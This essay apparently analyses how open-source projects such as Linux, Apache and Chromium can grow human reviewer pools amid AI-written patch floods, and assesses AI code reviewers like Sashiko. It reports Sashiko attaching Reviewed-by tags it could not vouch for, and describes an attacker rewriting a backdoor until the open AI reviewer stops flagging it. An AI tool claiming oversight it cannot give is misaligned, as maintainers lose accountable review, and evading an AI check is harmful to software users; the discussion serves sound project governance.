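Suppose a project has N trusted reviewers, and each starts training m people a year. The project promotes a fraction s of those people T years later, and a fraction a of its reviewers leaves each year.

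If 100 reviewers each start training two people every five years, m is 0.4 and the group takes on 40 trainees a year. If half of them succeed after a year of training, 20 people join the pool. If 15% of the reviewers leave each year, the pool grows by about five people.

The exact figure is slightly lower because of the delay. The people who become reviewers today started T years ago, when the pool was smaller and took on fewer trainees, but the people who leave come from today's larger pool:

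change in N per year = m × s × N(T years ago) − a × N(today)

If the pool grows steadily at a rate r, it multiplies by e^(rT) in T years. The old pool was therefore N / e^(rT), and the change per year is r × N. Putting both into the equation and dividing by N gives r = ms / e^(rT) − a, or:

ms = (r + a) × e^(rT)

The product ms is the number of successful promotions each reviewer has to start per year. In the brackets, r accounts for growth and a accounts for replacing people who leave. The factor e^(rT) adjusts for the delay. Because r is a continuous rate, a pool that triples every year has an r of ln 3, about 1.10.

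In the example, ms is 0.2, a is 0.15 and T is 1 year. The equation gives an r of about 0.042, or growth of 4.3% a year. These inputs are illustrative, though a one-year wait is within the range that researchers have measured.

Suppose the project can review everything it receives today, but submissions triple every year while its review capacity grows by 4.3%. It could then review 35% of submissions after one year and 12% after two.

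The table shows how many successful promotions each reviewer would have to start every year to keep up with different growth rates if 15% of reviewers leave annually. The last column assumes that capacity grows only with the square root of the number of reviewers, as it roughly did for kernel maintainers who shared files.

| Yearly growth in changes to review | Promotion takes a year | Promotion is instant | Promotion takes a year, square-root capacity |
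|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| Doubling | 1.7 | 0.84 | 6.1 |
| Tripling | 3.7 | 1.25 | 21 |

Growth of 10% looks manageable, but tripling does not. For 10% growth, each reviewer would need to produce one new reviewer about every four years. Tripling would require 3.7 a year from each reviewer. In the earlier training example, each successful promotion took 108 hours of experienced reviewers' time, so 3.7 promotions would take about 400 hours. Someone who reviews for six hours a week spends 312 hours a year on it, so they couldn't train that many people even if they stopped reviewing altogether.

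### What a project can change

A project can try to train more people, keep its reviewers longer or promote candidates sooner. Starting from the example, these have very different effects:

| Change to the example | Growth of the pool per year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Promotion takes six months instead of a year | 4.7% |
| Half as many reviewers leave | 11% |
| Twice as many successful trainees per reviewer | 20% |
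| All three | 31% |

Speeding up promotion barely helps a pool that grows this slowly, because last year's pool was almost as large as this year's. It helps much more when growth is fast. If the number of code changes triples every year, instant promotion cuts the number of promotions each reviewer must start by two thirds.

Cutting attrition from 15% to zero makes little difference to a project that has to triple its pool of reviewers, but in the example a rise from 15% to 25% would turn growth of 4.3% into a decline of 4.1%. AI output alone could cause such a rise. Tom's Hardware reported that the kernel reviewer who stepped back in November 2026 blamed poor AI-written patches. Each departure also leaves the remaining reviewers with more of these patches.

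### Committers, maintainers and owners over time

Apache has the best record of its number of trusted reviewers. The Apache Software Foundation (2016) reported 5,300 committers in June 2016. The later rows come from an Apache Software Foundation (2024) announcement, the foundation's next yearly summary and its *FY2026 Annual Report*. The foundation's financial years end in April.

| | Committers | Projects | Software releases in the year |
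|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 5,300 | more than 350 | – |
| Year to April 2024 | 8,400 | more than 320 | 869 |
| Year to April 2025 | 9,905 | 295 | 1,310 |
| Year to April 2026 | 10,225 | 302 | 1,709 |

Over the ten years, the number of committers grew by an average of 6.8% a year. In the latest year it grew by 3.2%, while releases rose by 30%. The ten-year average seems more reliable than the growth in any single year. The previous year's increase of almost 18% is suspicious, because the starting count of 8,400 is a round figure and the foundation may have changed how it counted. Growth within the latest year was also oddly uneven. Apache welcomed its 10,000th committer in December 2025, which implies that it added 95 committers in the first seven or eight months and 225 in the rest.

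The number of active reviewers has probably grown more slowly than even that average. Apache committers keep their status for life, so the total hardly falls when people stop reviewing. The latest increase, 320, is therefore closer to the number of promotions than to the net growth in active reviewers. If 15% of active committers stop each year, 320 promotions are just enough to replace the leavers from a pool of about 2,100, and a larger pool would have shrunk.

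The kernel's figures are less complete. Jones counted 1,046 maintainers in October 2015, and *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) gives 1,142 for Linux 4.8, which came out a year later. That is a 9% rise if both counts used the same method. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of the maintainers and reviewers listed in the kernel's MAINTAINERS file.

The length of the Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file is a crude substitute for a count of reviewers. One copy, from no later than May 2025, has 26,844 lines, and by the beginning of April 2026 the file had 29,204, or 9% more. But the file also gets longer when a section lists more directories, and a new section may name someone who already looks after ten others.

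An entry in the MAINTAINERS file also doesn't mean that anyone is reviewing. Vetter (2018), commenting on LWN as "blackwood", rejected counting entries for that reason, and because some people do a maintainer's work in areas where the file doesn't list them. Corbet's *MAINTAINERS truth and fiction* (2021) compared the file's 2,280 sections with the code's history and found 17 that seemed to have no active maintainer, although each had received at least 50 commits in the past year. One was probably a false alarm caused by an unusual email address. For another, the drivers for I2C hardware, Wolfram Sang was filling in when he had time.

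Hara's two counts of OWNERS files are the only ones available for Chromium. Between 2021 and July 2022, the number of names fell by 1.6% while the number of files rose by 12%. Hara removed about 500 inactive owners during that period, so developers must have added at least 390 names (not necessarily new people), or 6% of the names left after the removal.

The lists at Apache and in the kernel grew by 3% to 9% a year in most of the periods with available figures. That is close to the 4.3% in the example, and it probably overstates the projects' actual growth in reviewers.

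### Does a bigger pool promote more people?

The model also optimistically assumes that twice as many reviewers will train twice as many successors. Linux didn't grow like that in its early years. According to *Closed source versus open source in a model of software bug dynamics*, the number of programmers in Linux's CREDITS file was about 80 + 0.1d, where d is the number of days since version 1.0. That is about 37 more people each year, regardless of how many were already listed, so the yearly growth rate falls from 46% at the start to 9% once the file has 400 names.

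If a project promotes a fixed number of reviewers each year, P, and loses a fixed fraction of its reviewers each year, a, its number of reviewers levels off at P / a, because as many people then leave as join. A project that promotes 30 people a year and loses 15% of its reviewers a year levels off at 200 reviewers.

The supply of newcomers may set such a limit in the kernel. Corbet has noted for years that each release has roughly 300 first-time developers. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% never appeared in another release, and 1,067 contributed to at least one release in 2025. That is about 300 lasting contributors for each year of arrivals. If the kernel had 1,500 trusted reviewers and all 300 joined them each year, ms would be only about 0.2. Most will never become reviewers, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

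### How fast the work is growing

Tripling every year is a reasonable estimate of the growth in pull requests across GitHub, where the total may have more than doubled between March and September 2026. It is probably too high for a typical established project. The 294 popular projects that Afroz and colleagues studied received only 6.8% more pull requests than expected in 2025, though that was before the steepest growth.

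Apache's security committee received 2,788 email threads, excluding spam, in the year to April 2026, 176% more than the year before. About 1,860 reported possible vulnerabilities. At the end of that period, 651 issues were waiting for someone to decide whether they were real, and another 230 were confirmed but not yet fixed in a release. Since January the committee has received many reports from people who used AI to find the problem or write it up. Vulnerability reports are separate from code changes, but the project members who have to judge them are often the same people who review code.

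Kernel networking has unusually good data because its maintainer Jakub Kicinski publishes figures for each release. *netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) compares the development cycle that ended in April 2026 with the one for Linux 6.18, about half a year earlier. Messages to the mailing list rose by 21% and the number of people taking part by 12%, but the core maintainers committed only 1.6% more changes. The number of first-time authors rose from 76 to 107. The five busiest reviewers were the same as in the previous cycle, in the same order.

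Growth was slower over a longer period. Kicinski (2024), in *netdev development stats for 6.13*, reported 293 messages and 21 commits a day. By April 2026 there were 318 messages and 24 commits a day, so messages rose by 9% and commits by 14% over 17 months. The 21% increase is partly a recovery from a quieter period.

Yet Kicinski wrote in April that the extra work was "pushing us beyond our limits". People from a different company than the author had reviewed just 42.9% of changes, the lowest share he had recorded. The increase was far smaller than a tripling, but it strained a well-staffed part of the kernel because each change also took more work. Newcomers needed more help, and authors posted 10% more versions of their patches on average.

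The number of changes the kernel accepts has since jumped. Torvalds takes in most of the new code for a release during a merge window of about two weeks. LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window* counts 13,412 commits for the June 2026 window. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) repeats a count of 19,671 for the 7.4 window, which closed on 1 November. That would be a 47% rise in four months, or somewhat less if the second count includes merge commits, which the first excludes.

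No list of maintainers grew anywhere near that much. Maintainers must have worked longer, read faster, or accepted more changes that need little reading, and the commit counts don't show which.

### What paid reviewers would add

Companies already employ many of the kernel's trusted reviewers, which limits how much more hiring can make up for slow promotion. In Linux 6.19, people Corbet lists as having no employer made just 1.6% of the sign-offs that maintainers added to other people's patches, and people whose employer he didn't know made another 3.1%. Meta's staff wrote 2.6% of the changes and made 11.8% of the sign-offs, and Kicinski made most of Meta's sign-offs. If another company hired him, the kernel would benefit only if he got more time to review.

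Apache has more money for hiring, but still not much. MyChesCo's *Apache Revenue Jumps as AI, Security Spending Expands* reports that the foundation had revenue of $3.87 million and a surplus of $1.45 million in the year to April 2026. It would probably have had no surplus without a $1.5 million contribution from the AI company Anthropic. Apache's security committee has one paid administrator.

If a full-time reviewer costs $150,000 a year, the surplus would pay for about ten. Together they might work 16,000 hours a year, as much as 155 volunteers who each give two hours a week. That would really help a few projects, but spread across 302 projects it comes to about an hour a week for each.

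A burst of hiring also increases review capacity only once. Suppose a project doubles its pool of reviewers overnight and the pool then keeps growing by 4.3% a year. The extra capacity would be used up in about eight months if submissions triple every year, or in almost five years if they grow by 20% a year. To keep pace with tripling submissions by hiring alone, the project would have to roughly triple its payroll every year.

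Paying people to train reviewers has a more lasting effect than paying them to review. At 108 hours per promotion, ten full-time trainers could produce about 150 new reviewers a year, nearly half as many as the 320 committers Apache added. If each new reviewer gave two hours a week, together they would contribute about as many hours in their first year as the trainers would have by reviewing, and most would still be contributing the year after. This assumes that enough candidates are willing and that ten people know the code of hundreds of projects well enough to teach it. Both are unlikely at full scale, but a project with one paid maintainer could try it.

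Companies can also provide reviewers in return for what they submit. Kicinski scores each company by roughly the number of patches its people review minus the number they post. In April 2026, Meta scored +556 and the chipmaker NXP scored −112. He now uses the scores to help decide which patches to read first, and a negative score can delay a company's patches by up to two days.

A rule like this ties the amount of review to the amount of code, which promoting reviewers doesn't do. If a company's AI agents double its output, the company has to review twice as much to keep its score. But the rule works best on companies that send patches regularly. Someone who sends one AI-written fix from a private address has little to lose from a two-day delay. A company could also improve its score with shallow reviews.

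### Submissions that need little review

Many submissions are not worth a full review, so review work can grow more slowly than the number of submissions. For example, a project might get 100 changes a month and spend an hour reviewing each. If submissions triple and the extra 200 are obvious slop that a maintainer can close in three minutes each, the work rises from 100 hours to 110. If the extra changes all look plausible and need a full review, it rises to 300 hours.

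This objection therefore gets weaker as AI tools improve. It also doesn't account for extra rounds of revision. Networking developers send about 150 patches to the list each working day, more than four for every one the core maintainers commit, partly because authors post new versions. In the first cycle when an AI tool reviewed every submission, the average patch series went from 1.96 versions to 2.24, according to *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (Kicinski, 2026). The extra versions can improve the code, but people still have to look at them.

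Projects can also reduce reviewers' work by deleting obsolete code that people would otherwise send changes to. Linux 7.1 dropped more than 140,000 lines of obsolete networking drivers, and *Kernel 7.1* (Raman, 2026) attributes the removal to security reports written with AI. In November 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman removed the vme_user driver, which nobody used any more. OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) quotes his explanation that AI models were "falling all over themselves" to find security bugs in it. Deleting such code does almost no harm to users, but a project has only a limited amount of it.

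The surge in submissions may also subside. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds suggested in November that the worst might be over. People may well run out of easy bugs to fix, and a mature program needs a limited number of new features. That would stop the gap from widening but wouldn't close it. If submissions triple once and then stay level, a reviewer pool that grows by 4.3% a year would need 26 years to catch up, or four years with all three improvements in the earlier table.

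### Faster reviewers

AI could help each reviewer get through more changes, but a one-time gain in speed raises capacity only once, as a single round of hiring would. Respondents to a Linux Foundation survey reported time savings that would let them review about 1.7 times as many changes. If submissions tripled every year, their growth would use up that gain in about six months.

If reviewers get faster every year, however, fewer new people are needed. If submissions triple yearly and each reviewer gets twice as fast every year, the pool has to grow by 50% a year, and each reviewer has to start 0.83 successful promotions instead of 3.7. If reviewers get three times as fast every year, the project only has to replace those who leave.

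So far there is little sign of such a trend in the kernel. Kicinski estimated in April that networking maintainers were spending about half their time trying to disprove problems that AI reviews raised. The tools were new then and have probably improved since, so the estimate is a poor guide to 2027.

AI might also shorten training by explaining unfamiliar code to candidates, but this would make little difference while pools grow at their current rates. It would help more if AI reduced the hours that experienced reviewers spend on each trainee. If it halved the 108 hours, reviewers could train twice as many people in the same time, and the pool in the example would grow by 20% a year, provided that enough candidates came forward.

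### The assumption that matters most

The result depends mostly on how fast the work that needs human judgement grows compared with how fast each reviewer speeds up. If that work grows by 25% instead of tripling, the number of promotions each reviewer must start falls from 3.7 a year to 0.47. No plausible change in attrition or time to promotion has as large an effect.

If review work grows 10% to 30% more each year than reviewers' speed does, a project can keep up by promoting people. Near 30%, though, it would have to improve training, improve retention and promote faster all at once, which few projects seem to be doing now. At 50%, each reviewer would have to train a new one almost every year, and a few years of high attrition would leave the project permanently behind. If the work tripled each year relative to reviewers' speed, none of the promotion systems described here could keep up.

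Judging by its messages and commits, kernel networking was probably within the manageable range until early 2026. The 7.4 merge window and Apache's security reports suggest that some projects have since moved outside that range. These figures don't measure hours of review, the quantity used in the model, and none of these projects records them.

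## Whether AI reviewers can stand in for promoted people

If projects can't promote people as fast as changes arrive, software might do some of the reviewing. How much that would help depends on which job the AI does:

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Human work it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults first | A change and the code around it | A list of suspected faults | Part of the search for bugs |
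| Approving | The same, plus what the change is meant to do | Accept or reject | The whole review |
| Training | A change and a candidate's questions or draft review | Explanations and feedback | Some of an experienced reviewer's teaching time |

A project would still need a trusted person to approve each change unless an AI could do so itself. Most of the evidence is about AI finding faults in changes rather than approving them.

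### Finding faults first

Until recently, automatic tools did little of the kernel's reviewing. Lin and colleagues sorted 220 replies sent to the memory-management mailing list between 2015 and 2025, and found that only 7.3% came from tools such as automated testers. The largest group, 40%, came from people discussing design.

The same researchers built FLINT, which uses an AI model to turn reviewers' advice in old discussion threads into general rules, each linked to the emails behind it. Under one rule, code that has to keep running should not make memory requests that might fail, unless it has a fallback. FLINT drew 5,211 rules from 177 threads, then reduced them to 1,029 by dropping vague ones and merging those on the same topic.

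When a new patch arrives, FLINT looks up the functions and data types it uses, selects the relevant rules and asks the model to find problems. It then rechecks those problems against the whole patch series, because a later patch often completes what an earlier one left unfinished. The developer gets a report that cites the rules and their sources.

FLINT found two new problems during the development of Linux 6.18 (an inconsistently named function and a misused variable) and seven in earlier versions. The researchers checked 20 of its reports by hand and judged seven false, compared with 11 of 20 from the same model without the rules or the extra code. Chance could explain a difference that small. They accepted a report only if kernel developers had fixed or discussed the problem, so some of the reports they judged false may be real.

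FLINT beat the plain model at finding locking errors but did worse on design and style, the subjects of about half the replies in the sample. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better.

Gushchin (2026) announced Sashiko, the Linux kernel's best-known AI reviewer, in March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It reviews patches sent to the kernel's mailing lists, and Google pays for the computing. According to Sashiko's documentation, it found 53.6% of the bugs behind 1,000 recent fixes. Its developers call this "in some sense" better than human reviewers, who had missed all of these bugs.

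That comparison is unfair to people, because the test includes only bugs that people missed. Suppose 100 patches each contain a bug and reviewers catch 70. An AI that catches 54% of the other 30 catches 16, but nobody knows how many of the 70 it would have caught. The result is still a good reason to use both, since only 14 bugs get through instead of 30.

### False alarms and saved time

According to Sashiko's documentation, well under 20% of its reports are false alarms, based on limited manual checks. In a heated thread in May, the maintainer Kozlowski put the figure at 80–90% (*Stop false review statements*, 2026). Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of the reports he had seen were right.

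Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how many patches are faulty. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. If 10% of the functions were faulty, about 35% of those the reviewers rejected would be correct. If 30% were faulty, 12% would be. Under a different set of labels for which functions were correct, the figures are 59% and 27%. The same tool therefore looks worse to a maintainer whose contributors send fewer faulty patches.

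Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, writes that on difficult parts of the kernel Sashiko sometimes reports bugs based on hardware details that don't exist. Tabba, who wrote the guides Sashiko uses for two such areas, attributes these false reports to guides that leave out facts the model needs. Tabba considers them worse than missed bugs because they are plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them.

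People also measure accuracy in different ways. Andrew Morton, who wanted Sashiko to become a mandatory part of memory-management review, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes pointed out that this was the share of reviews containing a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, about 2.3 per review. At that rate, if 60 of every 100 reviews contained one real bug and every other finding was wrong, about 26% of the findings would be right.

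That analysis also found that 19% of the reviews reported faults the patch's author hadn't introduced. In those reviews, the older faults took up 28% of the text on average. Reporting them helps the kernel, but a newcomer who sent one small fix may feel obliged to deal with someone else's bug.

No study here timed reviewers with and without AI. The largest source of evidence on time is a survey at Microsoft by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the questions about AI review, 68% said it made them faster and 11% said it made them slower. On quality, 78% said it improved their reviews and 4% said it made them worse.

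Yet people who used AI to review did not find it any easier to keep up with the number of changes. They reported slightly more difficulty, probably because developers with long queues are keener to try it. They also described these problems as occurring at least half the time:

- AI comments missed important issues (54%).
- They worried that their own review was inadequate after relying on AI (46%).
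- AI comments were wrong (35%).
- AI comments were hard or slow to verify (28%).

Whether a trusted reviewer saves time depends largely on who checks the AI's findings. Suppose an AI review has 2.3 findings on average and each takes ten minutes to check. If the maintainer checks them, the AI has to save at least 23 minutes elsewhere to be worthwhile. If the change's author checks them before asking for a review, the maintainer gets a cleaner change without spending that time. The Microsoft developers rated a check by the author before submission, with or without AI, as the most helpful of the measures that teams and organisations could take. In kernel networking, however, Kicinski found that the maintainers did much of this checking.

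Code authors can also misjudge AI review comments. One interviewee had seen people introduce new problems by changing working code to satisfy an AI comment that only seemed to make sense. Newcomers are the most likely to make this mistake.

### Approving on an AI's verdict

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both false alarms, which waste time, and false approvals, which let bugs into the software. It used 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but couldn't see the stricter tests or the official fix.

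| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the models rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, or 8.6%.

Suppose 1,000 patches pass a project's tests and 167 of them are wrong, the share Shen and colleagues calculate for Django patches in this benchmark. Opus at high effort would accept 75 of the wrong patches and, at its overall false-alarm rate, reject 71 of the 833 correct ones. If people read only the 163 rejected patches, they would read 84% fewer patches. About 9% of the patches accepted without human review would be wrong, compared with 17% if the project accepted all 1,000.

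Whether that is good enough depends on how many of the 167 the project's own reviewers would catch, which the experiment didn't measure. For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the original problem report may not require what the failed test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviews to decide whether code can be merged. That gives them a reason to report good results, but they concluded that no setting was a strong safeguard.

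Price would not stop a project from trying this, since an Opus review cost about nine cents.

### What the rules allow

In May 2026, Linux kernel developers had to decide whether an AI could give a Reviewed-by tag, because the AI reviewer Sashiko had started adding these tags to patches. Kozlowski objected that a tool can't make the reviewer's statement of oversight. Roeck asked where that was written in the rules. Corbet, who wrote the statement, replied that he had been thinking of human reviewers, since automated ones "weren't really on the radar". He suggested a separate "Scanned-by" tag.

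Konstantin Ryabitsev gave a more practical reason. Kernel tools often send later messages about a commit to the people named in its tags, and he thinks anyone who adds their name takes on a binding responsibility for the change. Roman Gushchin said he had only wanted to tell maintainers when Sashiko found nothing wrong. He paused the tags and agreed to report those results in plain text instead.

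Kozlowski then proposed wording for the rules in *[PATCH v2] docs* (2026), and since 25 May the Linux kernel documentation's *submitting-patches.rst* has specified that a reviewer is a person. People can still use AI to help them review. The documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that an AI must not add a Signed-off-by tag to code it helped write, and that the person who submits the patch is fully responsible for it.

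The other projects draw the line in different places:

| | May an AI's approval replace a person's? | Who answers for the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | An AI can't give a Reviewed-by tag, but a patch doesn't always need one | The person who submits it and the maintainer who applies it |
| Chromium | Only a bot's, for verifiably safe changes, and never an owner's | The committers who vouch for it |
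| Apache | Each project decides | The person who submits or commits it |

Chromium requires approval from another committer for anything its bot, Rubber Stamper, can't handle. Apache's database project Cloudberry treats AI comments as optional hints and requires a committer to approve every pull request, according to *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions*. Apache Fory's *AI Contribution Policy* makes the human submitter responsible for correctness, safety and upkeep. Apache's *Policy recommendations*, an unofficial draft for the whole foundation, says people are responsible for what they commit and should be able to explain it, but projects may ignore this advice.

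These rules control whose name appears on an approval but can't ensure that the person has read the change. A kernel maintainer could apply a patch after looking only at Sashiko's report, and an Apache committer could select "Approve" because an AI agent had. A project can in effect start accepting AI approvals without deciding to. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes because an AI agent has, and that this is making code worse. He is judging from the outside and gives no count, but the worries about overreliance at Microsoft suggest that DataFusion isn't unusual.

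### Correct code for the wrong problem

Lamb's main objection to AI approval is that a change can be correct and still be a mistake. He sees many AI-written changes that solve the wrong problem or one nobody has, or that treat a symptom rather than its cause. He concedes that all of these faults are common in human work too.

His best example is a series of patches to the way DataFusion plans subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Different authors each added a special case for some new query, and each patch caused a batch of bugs that produced wrong results. DataFusion stopped accepting these patches and started designing a solution for the general case. A reviewer who saw only one patch could easily have approved it. Someone had to notice that the patches kept coming and decide that the project needed a different approach.

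The newest evidence partly supports him. At Microsoft, 56% of developers said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. One described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after merging. FLINT's weakness on design also gives him some support. Shen and colleagues' models had an easier task, with a written description of the problem, but still accepted many faulty patches.

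None of this tests Lamb's claim directly. To do that, researchers could give AI reviewers a project's plans, bug reports and recent history, and ask them which changes its maintainers had rejected as unwanted. An AI that could read all 500 of DataFusion's open pull requests might have spotted the pattern in the subquery patches sooner than a busy person did. But it would still need to know what the maintainers wanted the software to become, and they may not have written that down or agreed on it.

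### When AI reviews better than people

The opposing case rests on the weaknesses of human review. Roeck says Sashiko has found many real bugs in patches that already had Reviewed-by tags, and that he trusts its feedback "significantly more than human reviews". In the Microsoft survey, 35% of developers said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired at the end of a long queue, so a project should compare it with the rushed review a change would otherwise get.

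AI models are also improving much faster than people are. *Council Policy Proposal*, a discussion of AI rules for the Linux distribution Fedora, covers a proposed ban on letting AI make the final decision about a contribution. One commenter asked why there should be such a rule if someone built a system that was right 99.999% of the time.

That argument is strong when the goal is finding bugs. If an AI catches more bugs than a project's reviewers do and raises few false alarms, people who repeat its search are wasting scarce time. Some companies have already gone further. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that people must not review the code. Lamb, however, says he knows of no important software in real use that agents wrote and maintain without people doing much of the reviewing.

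Kozlowski argued that the tag would be wrong however good the reviews were, because a tool can't take responsibility. Responsibility matters most when something goes wrong later and somebody has to explain the decision and fix the code, and may lose the right to approve more changes. A person or company could accept responsibility on an AI's behalf, but they would be vouching for thousands of changes they hadn't read, so they would need very good evidence that the AI reviews code well.

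Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Sashiko's software is open source, so anyone can run it on a patch privately. An attacker like Jia Tan could keep rewriting a backdoor until the tool no longer flagged it, and then submit it. With a human reviewer, each attempt risks exposure. AI reviewers can also change their verdicts on unchanged code. In the experiment on short functions, they rechecked 167 correct programs they had rejected and accepted 28 (17%). A project that relied on AI approval would be safer if it kept some checks private and still had a person read the most sensitive code.

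### Learning to review with AI

AI might be most useful for helping more people become reviewers. Among the Microsoft developers who described how they used AI to review, 79% used it to understand a change or guide their reading. Interviewees did this more often with unfamiliar code, which is also what a candidate faces when learning a new directory.

But AI can also take away the conversations in which people learn. In the same survey, 62% said that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor than it did before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "a pass through" to the code author's AI model. Newcomers could also lose practice. Apache DataFusion's contributor guide encourages people who are waiting for a review to review someone else's change, partly because it teaches them the code. They have less reason to if an AI has already commented on everything.

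In the Reviewed-by thread, kernel developer Laurent Pinchart similarly argued that a junior reviewer's early tags may be little more than noise, but that later ones become more valuable as the person improves. He would not be as patient with a bot, because it doesn't learn from maintainers' replies.

A project could use AI without losing that practice by adapting Chromium's shadow reviews. The candidate would review a change before seeing the AI's comments. An owner would then look mainly at where the two disagreed, which should take less time than reviewing the whole change again. FLINT's links to old discussions could show the candidate why a rule exists. The owner would still have to point out the AI's false alarms, because a beginner might mistake them for real problems. None of these studies tested whether people trained this way become better reviewers or become reviewers sooner.

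### Promoting an AI on its record

Projects promote people on their record, and an AI reviewer builds one quickly. It could supply some of the evidence that projects look for, but not all of it:

| Evidence | What an AI could supply |
|---|---|
| Faults found in other people's changes | Plenty, if someone checks which were real |
| Good reviews of test cases | Hundreds of reviews in a few days |
| Months of steady work | Little, because persistence costs an AI no effort |
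| Learning from criticism | Only what its developers build into a new model or new instructions |
| Answering for the code later | Nothing, unless a person or company does it |

The developers of ext4, Ted Ts'o's filesystem, have given Sashiko something like a first promotion. At first, Sashiko sent its reviews only to each patch's author and the maintainer. Once the developers were satisfied with the rate of false alarms, they decided to have the reviews copied to the whole mailing list. Ts'o tends to ignore tags from people who haven't yet found bugs. By that standard Sashiko's reviews deserve attention, though it still can't approve anything.

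Going further is difficult because an AI reviewer can change overnight. A project can still rely on what it knows about a committer when she comes back from holiday, but if a company replaces the model behind an AI reviewer, the old record may no longer apply even though the name stays the same. Changing a setting can also alter how well the reviewer works. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus accepted 45% of wrong patches at high effort and 67% at low effort. A sponsor could lower the effort setting to save money without telling anyone.

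Google could also stop paying for Sashiko. Gushchin estimates that an average review uses 3.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. His own laptop processed a few hundred a second with a weaker model, so one review would take it hours. Without Google's money, the kernel project would have to find another sponsor or accept a cheaper reviewer with no track record.

A project can, however, retest an AI far more easily than a person. It could keep a collection of old patches with known faults and run every new model on them before trusting its verdicts. A model that misses 5% of such faults has only about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 out of 60. A perfect score on 60 would be fairly good evidence that a model misses fewer than 5% of similar faults. Equally good evidence that it misses fewer than 1% would require a perfect score on about 300. The collection would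 also need correct patches, because a model that rejected every patch would catch every fault.

A small directory may not have 60 suitable patches. Old patches also become less useful once their fixes appear in models' training data, so somebody has to keep adding new ones. Tabba proposes similar upkeep for the guides that Sashiko reads. Each part of the kernel would have a person responsible for its guide, and every rule would link to a real patch whose correct verdict is known. Tabba notes that there would still be no automatic check that a model with the right facts reaches the right conclusion.

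The kernel's public history will be of limited help in comparing models. The project used to ask contributors to name, in a tag, the AI model that had helped them. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reduced the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The tag covers help with writing patches, not reviewing them, and without the model's name, nobody can use it to find out which models' patches later needed fixing.

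An AI's first approval rights could be as narrow as a new Chromium owner's. A project might let it approve corrections to comments in one directory, then simple bug fixes that include a test. Whenever the model changed, the project could withdraw both rights until the AI passed a set of test patches again. At each step, reviewers who know the code well would have to choose the test patches and judge the results. These reviewers are already short of time, but one good set of test patches could save them from reading thousands of changes.
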